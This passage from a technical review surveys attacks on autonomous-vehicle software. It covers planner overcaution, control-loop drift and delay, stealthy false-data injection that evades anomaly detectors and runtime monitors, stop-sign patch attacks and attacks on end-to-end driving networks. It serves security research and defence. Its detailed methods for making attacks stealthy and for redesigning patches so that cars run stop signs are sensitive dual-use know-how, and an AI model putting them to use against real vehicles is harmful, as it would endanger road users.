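Zhang and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect errors by how they reach the plan. A direct error involves something the planner must respond to in almost any situation. A phantom object in the lane makes the vehicle stop, a missed object nearby leaves it no reason to brake, and a drifting position estimate steers it off the road. An indirect error, such as a misread sign, a late detection or a wrong forecast, affects information that matters only in some situations.

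| Indirect error | Scene where it does harm | Scene where it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign | Another car is crossing | The junction is empty |
| Late detection | Someone steps out just ahead | The road is clear |
| False forecast of a lane change | The other car is alongside or just ahead | The other car is far away |

An attacker can choose the place, such as a junction with poor visibility, but can't easily make another car cross at the right second. Success rates for indirect attacks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scene in which researchers measured them. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to evaluate how easily an attacker could create or find a vulnerable scene. They also suggest that vehicles assess the risk of the current scene and devote more of their defences to dangerous ones.

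### Is there still room to stop?

Even a direct error depends on timing. If an attack hides an obstacle and the obstacle then reappears, the vehicle needs a stopping distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle covers 6.9 metres before it brakes and 16.1 metres while braking, or about 23 metres in total.

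| Distance at which the obstacle reappears | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 m | The vehicle stops 7 m short |
| 20 m | It hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h |
| 10 m | It hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h |

So an attack on the detector could succeed in every frame until the obstacle was 30 metres away and still not cause a collision. If the tracker has deleted the obstacle's track, waiting 0.2 seconds for a new one adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance.

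The same formula applies to slow processing. One extra second of delay lengthens the stopping distance to 37 metres, so if an obstacle appeared 30 metres ahead, the vehicle would hit it at about 33 km/h.

At 100 km/h, the stopping distance is 78 metres, so an attack could end much earlier and still cause a crash. But it would have to work at long range, where a patch covers few pixels.

### Planners that stop for harmless objects

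A planner can also make a bad decision when all its inputs are correct. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where ordinary objects that aren't in the way make a vehicle stop or give up a manoeuvre. They call this semantic denial of service, because the software keeps running but the vehicle no longer does its job.

One case comes down to arithmetic. Apollo 5.0 kept a margin of 0.4 metres from every stationary obstacle beside its path. The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide, so objects just outside both edges left

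2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

Apollo planned for a vehicle 2.11 metres wide and treated the lane as blocked, although nothing stood in it. On a single-lane road, the vehicle would wait permanently.

Wan and colleagues built a testing tool, PlanFuzz, to find such flaws. They wrote rules that a sensible planner should follow, such as "stationary objects outside the lane must not stop the vehicle". PlanFuzz placed objects that met a rule's conditions and adjusted them until the planner broke the rule. It guided the search by measuring how close the comparisons in the planner's code came to producing the wrong decision. It gave the planner the objects' true positions and sizes, so perception errors could not have caused the violations.

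PlanFuzz found nine flaws in two versions of Apollo's planner and one version of Autoware's. Seven could cause a permanent stop, one could prevent a necessary lane change, and one could cause an emergency stop. For instance, at a junction with stop signs, Apollo treated bicycles parked off the road as traffic that had arrived first and waited for them to leave.

The researchers reproduced three of the flaws in simulations of the complete driving systems. In one, Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane and was still there half an hour later. They also drove a real car manually between a box and a bin placed outside a marked lane, then ran Autoware on the recorded data. It decided to stop in every frame, but a person was driving, so the test doesn't show how the car would have responded to that decision.

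Eight of the nine flaws came from overcautious settings or logic, and the other was probably a programming mistake. The overcautious ones are hard to remove because a smaller safety margin could cause collisions in other situations. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at low speed.

These flaws could also make sensor attacks easier. Zhang and colleagues propose that an attacker could exploit the planner's caution by placing phantom objects beside the road, without having to put them in the vehicle's path. They have not tested this.

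Apollo's planner still had serious faults in a later version. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated traffic scenarios on version 7.0 and traced 520 cases of hazardous behaviour to 15 causes. They fixed four of these causes, and the problems disappeared. The scenarios varied the behaviour of other vehicles and involved no sensor attack. They exercised only 63% of the decision branches in the planner's code, so more faults may remain.

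### Short and lasting errors in the control loop

A controller repeatedly measures how far the vehicle is from its planned path and corrects part of the difference. In the small cars used in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a network picks a target point on the road in each camera image. A proportional controller converts the point's horizontal position into a steering angle, and the motor software limits how abruptly the commands change.

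Suppose a controller removes a tenth of the measured sideways offset in each cycle. A single reading that is wrong by 1 metre moves the car 10 centimetres. If the readings after it are correct, about 3.5 centimetres of that displacement remain ten cycles later.

If every reading is wrong by 1 metre, the car is 65 centimetres off after ten cycles and 88 centimetres off after twenty. It settles 1 metre from the correct line, where the measured offset is zero and the controller stops correcting. Steering limits slow the drift but don't change where the car settles. Because the drift is gradual, the lane-centring attacks described earlier had to mislead the camera over many frames.

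### Correct commands that arrive late

Feedback also fails if the measurements are correct but old. Suppose the controller removes half of the measured offset in each cycle. With fresh readings, a 1-metre offset shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25 metres. If the readings are three cycles old, the controller keeps correcting an offset that is already gone. The car swings to 1.25 metres off on the other side, then to 1.5 metres off on the original side, and the swings keep growing.

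*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (Al Islam and El-Wakeel, 2026) demonstrated this kind of instability on a small robot car. The car sent its camera images to a remote server, which detected objects and lane markings, calculated the speed and turning rate, and sent the commands back. The researchers delayed or dropped data on the connection while the car drove around a track with three stop signs.

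| Interference | Driving | Stop signs obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows the lane | 3 of 3 |
| 100 ms delay | Deviates slightly near corners | 3 of 3 |
| 150 ms delay | Sways from side to side | 0 of 3 |
| 250 ms delay | Leaves the lane and fails to finish laps | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5% packet loss | Deviates slightly near corners | 2 of 3 |
| 2% packet loss | Sways from side to side | 1 of 3 |
| 5% packet loss | Leaves the lane and fails to finish laps | 1 of 3 |

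The image analysis remained accurate in these tests, so the timing alone caused the failures. The stop-sign results come from the paper's table, which shows worse results than its text describes. According to the text, the car obeyed all three signs at 0.5% packet loss, and violations began only at a delay of 150 milliseconds.

The thresholds apply to one small car on one track, and the paper doesn't report how often the researchers repeated each test. A car with onboard computing doesn't depend on such a connection, but the attack that floods a tracker with false objects caused a delay of more than a second inside the driving software, several times the delay that destabilised the robot car.

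### Attacks that no detector can recognise

A vehicle may also run an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when the sensor data don't fit normal driving. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, worked out when an attacker can push a vehicle into danger without triggering any such detector, however well designed. They describe the vehicle's motion as

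*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) + *Bu<sub>t</sub>* + *w<sub>t</sub>*.

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the vehicle's state, such as its position in the lane and heading, and *f* describes how that state changes without control. *Bu<sub>t</sub>* is the effect of the controller's command, and *w<sub>t</sub>* is random disturbance. A camera supplies an image that depends on the state, and other sensors supply noisy measurements. The controller and the detector both use these data.

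An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector raises an alarm more often during the attack than during normal driving. It is *ε*-stealthy if no detector's alarm rate under attack exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than *ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, a detector that gives false alarms 5% of the time would flag the attack at most 6% of the time.

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker starts with a tiny false offset *s*<sub>0</sub> and lets it develop just as the vehicle itself would without control:

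*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*s<sub>t</sub>*).

At each moment, the attacker replaces the real images and measurements with those that belong to the false state *e<sub>t</sub>* = *x<sub>t</sub>* − *s<sub>t</sub>*. If the vehicle's dynamics are linear, so that *f*(*x*) = *Ax*, subtracting the two equations gives

*e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *Ae<sub>t</sub>* + *Bu<sub>t</sub>* + *w<sub>t</sub>*.

This equation is the same as for a vehicle that is not under attack. The controller keeps the false state close to the middle of the lane, so the data look normal, while the real vehicle moves away by the growing offset *s<sub>t</sub>*. The only trace of the attack is the small jump at the start, which soon fades.

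The attack does serious damage under two conditions:

- **The vehicle is unstable without control.** A small offset must grow by itself. If the vehicle naturally returned to its path, *s<sub>t</sub>* would shrink.
- **The vehicle is stable with control.** The faster the controller removes disturbances, the faster the trace of the attack disappears.

A better controller can therefore make the attack harder to detect. A more accurate perception network can too, because it leaves less normal error to distinguish from the attack. For vehicles with nonlinear dynamics, the attacker may also need a good estimate of the vehicle's current state. Without one, the attacker may have to accept a higher risk of detection when causing a larger deviation.

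Khazraei and colleagues simulated lane keeping at 25 metres per second, starting with a false offset of 1 millimetre and a false heading of 0.001 radians. In their linear model, this heading moves the car sideways at 2.5 centimetres per second, so the car takes about 40 seconds to deviate by 1 metre. The attack pushed the car away from the middle of the road. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors raised the alarm no more often than without an attack.

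The theory assumes a very capable attacker, who knows the vehicle's dynamics and can falsify the camera images and other sensor data so that they agree. According to Khazraei and colleagues, physical spoofing may not be enough, and the attacker may have to alter the camera's software or intercept its connection. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a vehicle that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

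### Later results

*Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) extends the theory to general nonlinear systems. The conditions are similar, but they require the distance between two possible paths of the system to shrink with the controller and grow without it. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) applies the approach to simulated drones. By falsifying both the images of a landing marker and the sensor data, an attacker could, without triggering an alarm, prevent a drone from following a ground vehicle or landing on it.

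Attackers may need less knowledge than the original theory assumes. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack trained on recordings of normal driving, without a model of the vehicle or its detector. The attacker must still be able to read and overwrite messages on the vehicle's internal network. In simulation, the attack moved an electric car 2.51 metres out of its lane and evaded five intrusion detection systems. On a test rig with real truck hardware, it changed the speed by about 8 km/h.

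They also calculated what happens when an attack adds a small constant bias to the data. The result depends on *λ*, the factor by which the vehicle's own dynamics multiply an existing error at each step. If the bias contributes 1 centimetre per step, the error in the estimated state after 100 steps is:

- about 9 centimetres if *λ* = 0.9, where it stops growing;
- 1 metre if *λ* = 1, where it grows steadily;
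- about 27 metres if *λ* = 1.05, where it grows exponentially.

In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), an attack learned from recorded traffic had almost the same effect on a simulated lane change as one based on full knowledge of the vehicle, with peak departures of 1.27 and 1.25 respectively. The attacker could also use the recordings alone to estimate the normal range of the detector's error signal to within about 1%.

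The tests with five intrusion detection systems don't show that the attack is undetectable. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) stresses that a different type of detector may catch an attack that the installed one misses.

Choosing which measurements to monitor can also prevent some attacks. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (Eslami, Yu and Pirani, 2026) studies false commands that move a car while leaving the monitored measurement unchanged. If the detector monitors only yaw rate (how fast the car turns), the hidden motion dies out. If it monitors only sideways acceleration, the hidden motion can grow in some cars, for example when worn rear tyres have lost grip. Monitoring both prevents this kind of attack, but an attacker who controls both the commands and the sensor data can still hide a deviation.

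### What runtime monitors catch

A runtime monitor checks the planner's or controller's behaviour while the vehicle is driving, and may correct it or start a recovery. It works best against large or lasting deviations.

A monitor that compares each sensor reading with a prediction can miss a false shift that grows slowly. Suppose it raises an alarm when the difference reaches 10 centimetres, and the prediction moves a fifth of the way towards the measured value after each reading. A sudden false shift of 1 metre triggers the alarm immediately. If the shift instead grows by 1 centimetre per reading, the prediction follows it and the difference never exceeds 5 centimetres. At 20 readings a second, the shift reaches 1 metre after five seconds without triggering the alarm.

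A lower threshold would catch slower drifts but cause more false alarms. The detectors in the lane-keeping simulation gave a false alarm in 5% of time steps. At 100 steps a second, that is about five false alarms every second, far too many for a car that brakes or stops in response. A practical monitor would need a much higher threshold, which would let an attacker cause faster drifts without being detected.

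A monitor also can't correct errors in information that it and the planner both use. If it checks the distance to every object on the planner's list, it will approve a path through an object missing from the list.

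## How often does fooling a detector change how the vehicle drives?

Researchers have tested most attacks on detectors only against the detector itself. In tests of a complete driving system, attacks that fool the detector in most frames often leave the vehicle's behaviour unchanged. But a different speed, a shorter tracker memory or a better-designed patch can make the same car run a stop sign in nearly every trial.

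How much a success rate says about driving depends on the kind of test:

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Errors of one network, or of several connected modules | How the vehicle's reaction would change what its sensors record next |
| Closed-loop simulation | The vehicle's behaviour at many speeds and in many conditions | Differences between simulated and real sensors, roads and vehicles |
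| Real research vehicle | The effect with real sensors and a real road | High speeds, dangerous situations and large numbers of repetitions |
| Commercial product | The effect on software that people use | The causes, because researchers see only the display or the car's movement |

Several of the LiDAR and planning experiments described earlier used a real vehicle but weren't system-level tests, because a person drove while the software processed the data.

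### Few studies test the whole vehicle

A 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the work on attacks and defences (16 of 63 entries in its tables) tested the complete system. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. Earlier surveys of related fields suggest that these shares are unusually low. They found that all the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition had tested the complete system.

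Cost is one obstacle to testing attacks on a real vehicle. *PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) cites a price of about $250,000 for one fully equipped vehicle, and researchers also need a test track. Simulation is cheaper and safer, but adapting a simulator for attacks takes a lot of engineering.

Later surveys don't update the 25.4% figure because they count different things. Zhang and colleagues, whose review covers work up to 2025, report that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested under sensor fusion, but a study can test a whole vehicle without fusion. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues included only papers that reported a vehicle failure, so their collection can't provide a comparable share.

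### Three stop-sign attacks in PASS

Shen and colleagues used their simulation platform, PASS, to test three attacks that hide a stop sign from a camera detector. None of the stop-sign papers in their survey had included a system-level test.

The simulated car approached a stop sign on a straight city road. The researchers tested 45 scenarios, combining five speeds (10 to 30 mph, or 16 to 48 km/h), three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. The software consisted of a detector, a tracker, a planner and a controller. One version estimated the distance to the sign from a map, and another from the sign's size in the image. A third version also combined the camera's detections with the stop sign stored in the map.

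The researchers generated the first attack, ShapeShifter, with its original code. They rebuilt the second, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), and their version fooled the detector in 66.4% of frames, close to the 63.5% in the original paper. They couldn't reproduce the third, Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB), so they made the detector fail at random at the rates reported in the SIB paper.

| Attack | Success in the best 50 consecutive frames | Success in all frames within 30 m | Car ran the stop sign |
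|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | 97–100% | 60–74% | Only at 10 mph |
| RP2 | 100% at 10 mph, 50–91% at higher speeds | 37–55% | Never |
| SIB | 100% at 10 mph, 47–100% at higher speeds | 21–68% | Never |

The near-perfect scores come from the best 50 frames of each approach. Over the full last 30 metres, all three attacks were much less reliable.

Even within 10 metres of the sign, ShapeShifter's success rate did not reliably predict whether the car would stop. At 10 mph, the attack worked in about 91% of frames, and the car drove past the sign every time in the two versions without the stored sign. In the version that used the stored sign, the car stopped. At higher speeds, the attack worked in 99–100% of frames, but the car always stopped.

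Shen and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the tracker, which kept the sign for 40 missed frames, or two seconds. The role of speed follows from the stopping-distance formula, with the tracker's memory *T* in place of the delay before braking. To keep the car from braking at all, an attack must begin its unbroken run of misses at least

*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

before the stop line. With the platform's values of 2 seconds and 3.4 metres per second squared, *d* is about 12 metres at 10 mph, 30 metres at 20 mph and 53 metres at 30 mph. ShapeShifter was most reliable within 10 metres, which is nearly enough at the lowest speed and far too late at the others.

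A car that has begun to brake can still run the sign, because the planner speeds the car up again if the tracker drops the sign. Fifty missed detections in a row would be enough to make the tracker drop it, but they have no effect if they occur before the detector first finds the sign.

Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a hacking contest that used an early version of PASS. Teams designed patches to hide a truck so that a simulated car would crash into it, but only a few teams caused a collision. One patch fooled the detector more than 60% of the time but didn't fool the tracker, and the car didn't crash.

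### Does the simulation match the road?

To check the simulator, Shen and colleagues printed a ShapeShifter sign and drove past it 20 times at 10 mph on a closed road, filming with a phone on the windscreen. They ran the detector on each video and compared its confidence, moment by moment, with its confidence in one simulated drive. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect linear match. They consider this sufficient for testing such attacks.

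The correlation is reasonable evidence that the simulated sign becomes harder or easier to detect at about the right moments, but the simulated confidence values could still be wrong. If they were always 0.1 too high, the correlation would be the same, but the detector would cross its threshold of 0.3 at a different distance. The check also covers only one attack at one speed, and it compares the detector's output, not the car's braking.

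### Adding the vehicle's physics to the attack

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, relied less on simulated images. They printed full-size stop signs with existing attack patterns, placed them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In the simulator, they randomly deleted correct detections to match these rates.

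The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never ran it. With one SIB pattern at 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 metres away, so it could still stop in time.

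An average over all distances can also include misses that the attack didn't cause. RP2 scored 71% against the YOLOv2 detector, but an ordinary stop sign would have scored 66% on the same measure, because YOLOv2 never detected one beyond 20 metres.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then made two changes to the way attackers optimise a pattern. The first concerns the sizes at which the sign appears during optimisation. Earlier methods chose these sizes evenly, but a real approach doesn't produce them evenly. With the earlier relation *w* = *fW*/*Z*, a constant speed *v* and *η* camera images per second, the number of images per pixel of width is

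*ηfW*/(*vw*²).

The camera therefore records about four times as many images in which the sign is around 50 pixels wide as images in which it is around 100 pixels wide. The redesigned attack uses sign sizes in these proportions.

The other change focuses the attack on a limited range of distances. Beyond that range, the detector can't find even an ordinary sign, and once the car is closer to the sign than its braking distance, hiding the sign no longer matters. Within the range, the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign rose from 31% to 69% on average after the redesign.

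| Attack and detector | Speed | Original: runs with a violation | Redesigned: runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

FTE is an attack from the 2022 paper *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. The table leaves out speeds at which the car didn't reliably stop for an ordinary sign, and the 10% result required a further adjustment to the pattern. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, but either change alone raised it to only 20–28%.

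The zeros in the table depend partly on the driving software. The researchers varied the tracker and the brakes at 35 mph. The original FTE pattern caused violations in half the runs when the tracker dropped the sign after five missed detections and the car braked gently. When the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, the original pattern caused no violations, but the redesigned one still caused them in at least 90% of runs.

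Existing attacks on pedestrian detection were also more dangerous than those on stop signs. A T-shirt pattern from 2020 led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average without the new design, and in 82% with it. These collisions became more frequent at higher speeds, whereas ShapeShifter worked only at the lowest speed in PASS. The two results are compatible because the T-shirt worked best from far away, where a fast car has to start braking, while ShapeShifter worked best close to the sign.

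The study only tested an attacker with white-box knowledge of the detector. Its simulator also decided separately for each frame whether to delete a detection. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, so the simulation may have understated the effect of some attacks.

### Production cars that remember signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving. It did not establish whether other cars were equally vulnerable.

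In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They used the attacks RP2, SIB and FTE to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They designed each black-box attack on one of two publicly available detectors. The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car.

In 28 of the 30 test cases, the attack never worked. In the other two, it worked in all three runs, both times against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

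The published rates didn't predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

Wang, Xie and colleagues identified one likely reason for the low success rate. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, although a tracker usually drops an object within three seconds.

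This memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose that the approach to a sign consists of *m* periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that an attack succeeds in each period with probability *x*. To hide a real sign, it must succeed in every period. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once:

P(hidden) = *x*<sup>*m*</sup> and P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

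With *x* = 50% and five periods, the attack hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. Averaging over all frames would give 50% for both.

The researchers applied a more detailed version of this formula to their own measurements of printed signs. For attackers with white-box knowledge, the estimated success rate of hiding attacks fell from 57% to 7% for RP2, from 87% to 45% for SIB and from 48% to 5% for FTE, but SIB's method for creating false signs reached 88%. The formula treats the periods as independent, so it may underestimate the success rate of a hiding attack whose successes tend to occur together.

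The 2025 tests described earlier, in which false signs almost always appeared on the displays of two commercial vehicles, fit this pattern.

The low success rate for hiding signs is encouraging, but it is unclear how many cars it applies to. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They base this on the total sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of four, and models from the same brand may use different software. They also drove at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park, and judged success by the display, so the tests don't show whether any car would have failed to brake.

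### Test systems that are too simple

Few researchers have access to a production car's software, so many of them build their own chain from a published detector, tracker and predictor. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a chain may not show how an attack would affect a real system.

A simple chain can exaggerate the danger because it lacks safeguards such as Apollo's smoothing of other vehicles' paths.

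A laboratory chain may also use a vulnerable method more often than a real system would. Apollo uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Suppose Apollo uses this predictor in 10% of encounters, and an attack succeeds in 60% of those and none of the others. The attack would then succeed in 6% of all encounters, but a laboratory chain that always uses the predictor would give a success rate of 60%.

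But testing the complete system can also understate the danger. If researchers ran Apollo only on roads with clear markings, they would never activate the vulnerable predictor and might conclude that the attack was harmless. An attacker who can choose an unmarked road would still succeed 60% of the time. Separate results for each prediction method would be more useful than one average.

Simple chains can also hide weaknesses that come from features only complete systems have. For example, a tracker that matches objects by position alone would not lose a car because of a wrong label, but the label-sensitive trackers in Apollo and Autoware might. A test that leaves out the system's memory for signs would underestimate how easily a false sign can reach the driver's display.

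## Is the path shorter in end-to-end driving systems and in drones?

An end-to-end driving system may have no explicit tracks to delete and no list of objects to check, and many drones don't track other objects at all, so both lack some of the barriers that stop errors in a modular car. But an error can still disappear inside a jointly trained network, or a safety check or another sensor can stop it.

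### What a jointly trained network keeps

Early end-to-end systems had a very short path. PilotNet, a network trained on human driving, converted camera images straight into steering commands.

To attack an end-to-end driving system, an attacker only has to change the image in a way that shifts the output. *UniAda* (2026) describes a single disturbance, too faint for people to notice, that works on many different images and shifts both steering and acceleration. On three end-to-end systems, it caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than the closest earlier method did. These errors are in the networks' commands and don't show how far a car would leave its lane.

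Guan, Liu and colleagues explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that newer systems have more structure. UniAD, an influential network from 2023, still has parts for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. These parts exchange learned features, which are arrays of numbers, instead of finished boxes and labels.

The links therefore remain, but some of the hand-written rules disappear. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues explain why some attacks then fail against learned trackers. A conventional detector deletes duplicate boxes if they overlap by more than a fixed amount, and attacks that exploit this threshold don't work on trackers that learn to suppress duplicates. Tracker hijacking doesn't work either, because there is no Kalman filter to exploit.

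The learned replacements can also be attacked. One attack by Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues creates phantom tracks whose internal descriptions resemble those of real objects in the previous frame, so that the tracker assigns the real objects' histories to the phantoms. Another changes or erases the descriptions of real objects so that the tracker can't recognise them in the next frame. The researchers tested the trackers without a planner or a vehicle.

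Errors can also last longer in a network that learned to drive by imitating humans. Guan and colleagues explain that a network that leaves the human driver's course may enter situations that were rare in its training data, where further errors accumulate. The effects of a short disturbance could therefore outlast the disturbance itself. Some developers add artificial deviations to the training data so that the network learns to recover.

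### Which internal link is most sensitive?

When researchers disturbed individual links in several systems, the most sensitive links were close to the planner or the steering. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) compared how two inputs affected one network's planning. Noise and gaps in the map data had little effect, and the vehicle did not leave the road or get stuck significantly more often. The network depended much more on its bird's-eye-view features, an internal representation of the surroundings seen from above. These features probably already contained the road layout, making the map partly redundant.

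A University of Waterloo thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, tested a chain of two networks in a closed loop. The first finds the lane, and the second calculates the steering angle from the camera image and the detected lane. Attacks on the steering network quickly caused failures, while attacks on lane detection needed much larger disturbances for a comparable effect. The system is modular, but the result shows that the last learned component can be the most vulnerable. Retraining only the steering network on attacked examples made the driving safer.

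Prediction errors can also change the plan in jointly trained networks. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) edited the internal signals that represent where other vehicles will go. Some edits moved another vehicle's predicted path into the autonomous vehicle's own path, and others corrected a wrong prediction. Across three networks, the plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases, or about 62% overall.

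In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran UniAD on recorded nuScenes data. They added noise simultaneously to the camera images and to four sets of internal features, which describe the tracked objects, the map, the other vehicles' motion and the vehicle's own intended motion.

| Disturbance | Share of objects found | Average planning error | Collision rate of planned paths |
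|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| Images, with one pattern for all | 9.5% | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| Images, with a separate pattern for each | 5.1% | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Images and internal features | 5.1% | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The single pattern made the network miss most of the objects it would otherwise have found, but the planning error rose by only 20%. So a large detection error can have little effect on the plan, even when one network does both detection and planning. In the last two rows, the network found equally few objects, but the planning error was almost twice as large when the internal features were also disturbed.

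The experiment can't rank the links because the noise entered all of them together. It also assumes an attacker who can alter data inside the vehicle's software, so it measures how sensitive the network is, not what someone at the roadside could do. UniAD's final step, which isn't learned, adjusts the planned path to avoid collisions. The researchers did not disturb the features used only for this step, because their optimiser couldn't calculate through it.

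### Blurred images in a closed loop

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested how attacks on the cameras affect the driving of two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both combine cameras with LiDAR, and the attacks left the LiDAR data intact. The attacker could not query the agents or see inside them. The researchers simulated three kinds of disturbance:

- **Blur:** sound waves disturb the sensors that stabilise the camera image.
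- **Phantom objects:** small changes to the digital image make detectors report objects that aren't there.
- **Electromagnetic interference:** signals injected into the camera's circuits leave coloured stripes in the image.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, and running a red light by 0.7. An agent that completes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

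The table shows the scores when the attack affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. For phantom objects and interference, it shows the scores at the strongest setting tested. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.

| Agent and attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 |
| Transfuser, phantom objects | 5.4 | 22 | 60 |
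| Transfuser, interference | 0.26 | 100 | 22 |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Interfuser, phantom objects | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Interfuser, interference | 60 | 13 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, both agents failed almost completely, even though their LiDAR was intact. Interfuser finished 9% of the route and was on average 5.1 metres from the centre of its lane. Under continuous interference, Transfuser completed 0.26% of the route, or about 3 metres.

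At 20 frames per second, disturbing every eleventh frame affects about two frames a second, which was enough to cause infractions in most of the tests. A conventional tracker would usually keep following objects through such short gaps, so these agents may lack an effective substitute for its memory. But the experiment included no modular system for comparison.

The results for phantom objects and interference are too irregular to show how the damage depends on the frequency of the attack. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without one, because without an attack it made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time. All the tests used the same 1,130-metre simulated route, where a single collision could lower the score by 40 points. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a disturbance covers something important at a critical moment.

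They attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts the network's commands. This is plausible, but the two agents also differ in other ways, and the controller did not protect Interfuser against continuous blur.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares the overlapping views of three cameras across two successive frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of three attacks, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample. The test samples came from a different route than the training samples but contained the same three attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the detector would handle new attacks or attackers who know how it works and try to evade it. Two methods that look for unusual images in general recognised the blur but missed every image altered to create phantom objects. Sahu and colleagues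 leave the vehicle's response to an alarm for future work, but suggest a backup controller that brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

### Misleading the part that scores candidate paths

Some recent planners choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. A network converts the camera images into bird's-eye-view features *Z*, gives each candidate *v* a score *ℓ<sub>v</sub>*(*Z*), and selects the candidate with the highest score:

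*v*\* = arg max<sub>*v*</sub> *ℓ<sub>v</sub>*(*Z*).

A small change in the scores can therefore cause a large change in the plan. If a safe path scores 4.1 and a path off the road scores 4.0, an attack that lowers the first score and raises the second by 0.06 each makes the vehicle choose the path off the road. But a change too small to reverse their order doesn't affect which path the vehicle chooses.

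In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) exploit this with an attack called DERAIL. It alters the image so that the planner favours paths that drive forward regardless of other vehicles, swerve towards the edge of the road or brake abruptly. The attack assumes the attacker knows the whole network. They tested it against four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, by making faint changes to the front camera's image.

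| Planner | Overall score (0–1) | Collisions | Leaving the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 → 0.37 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
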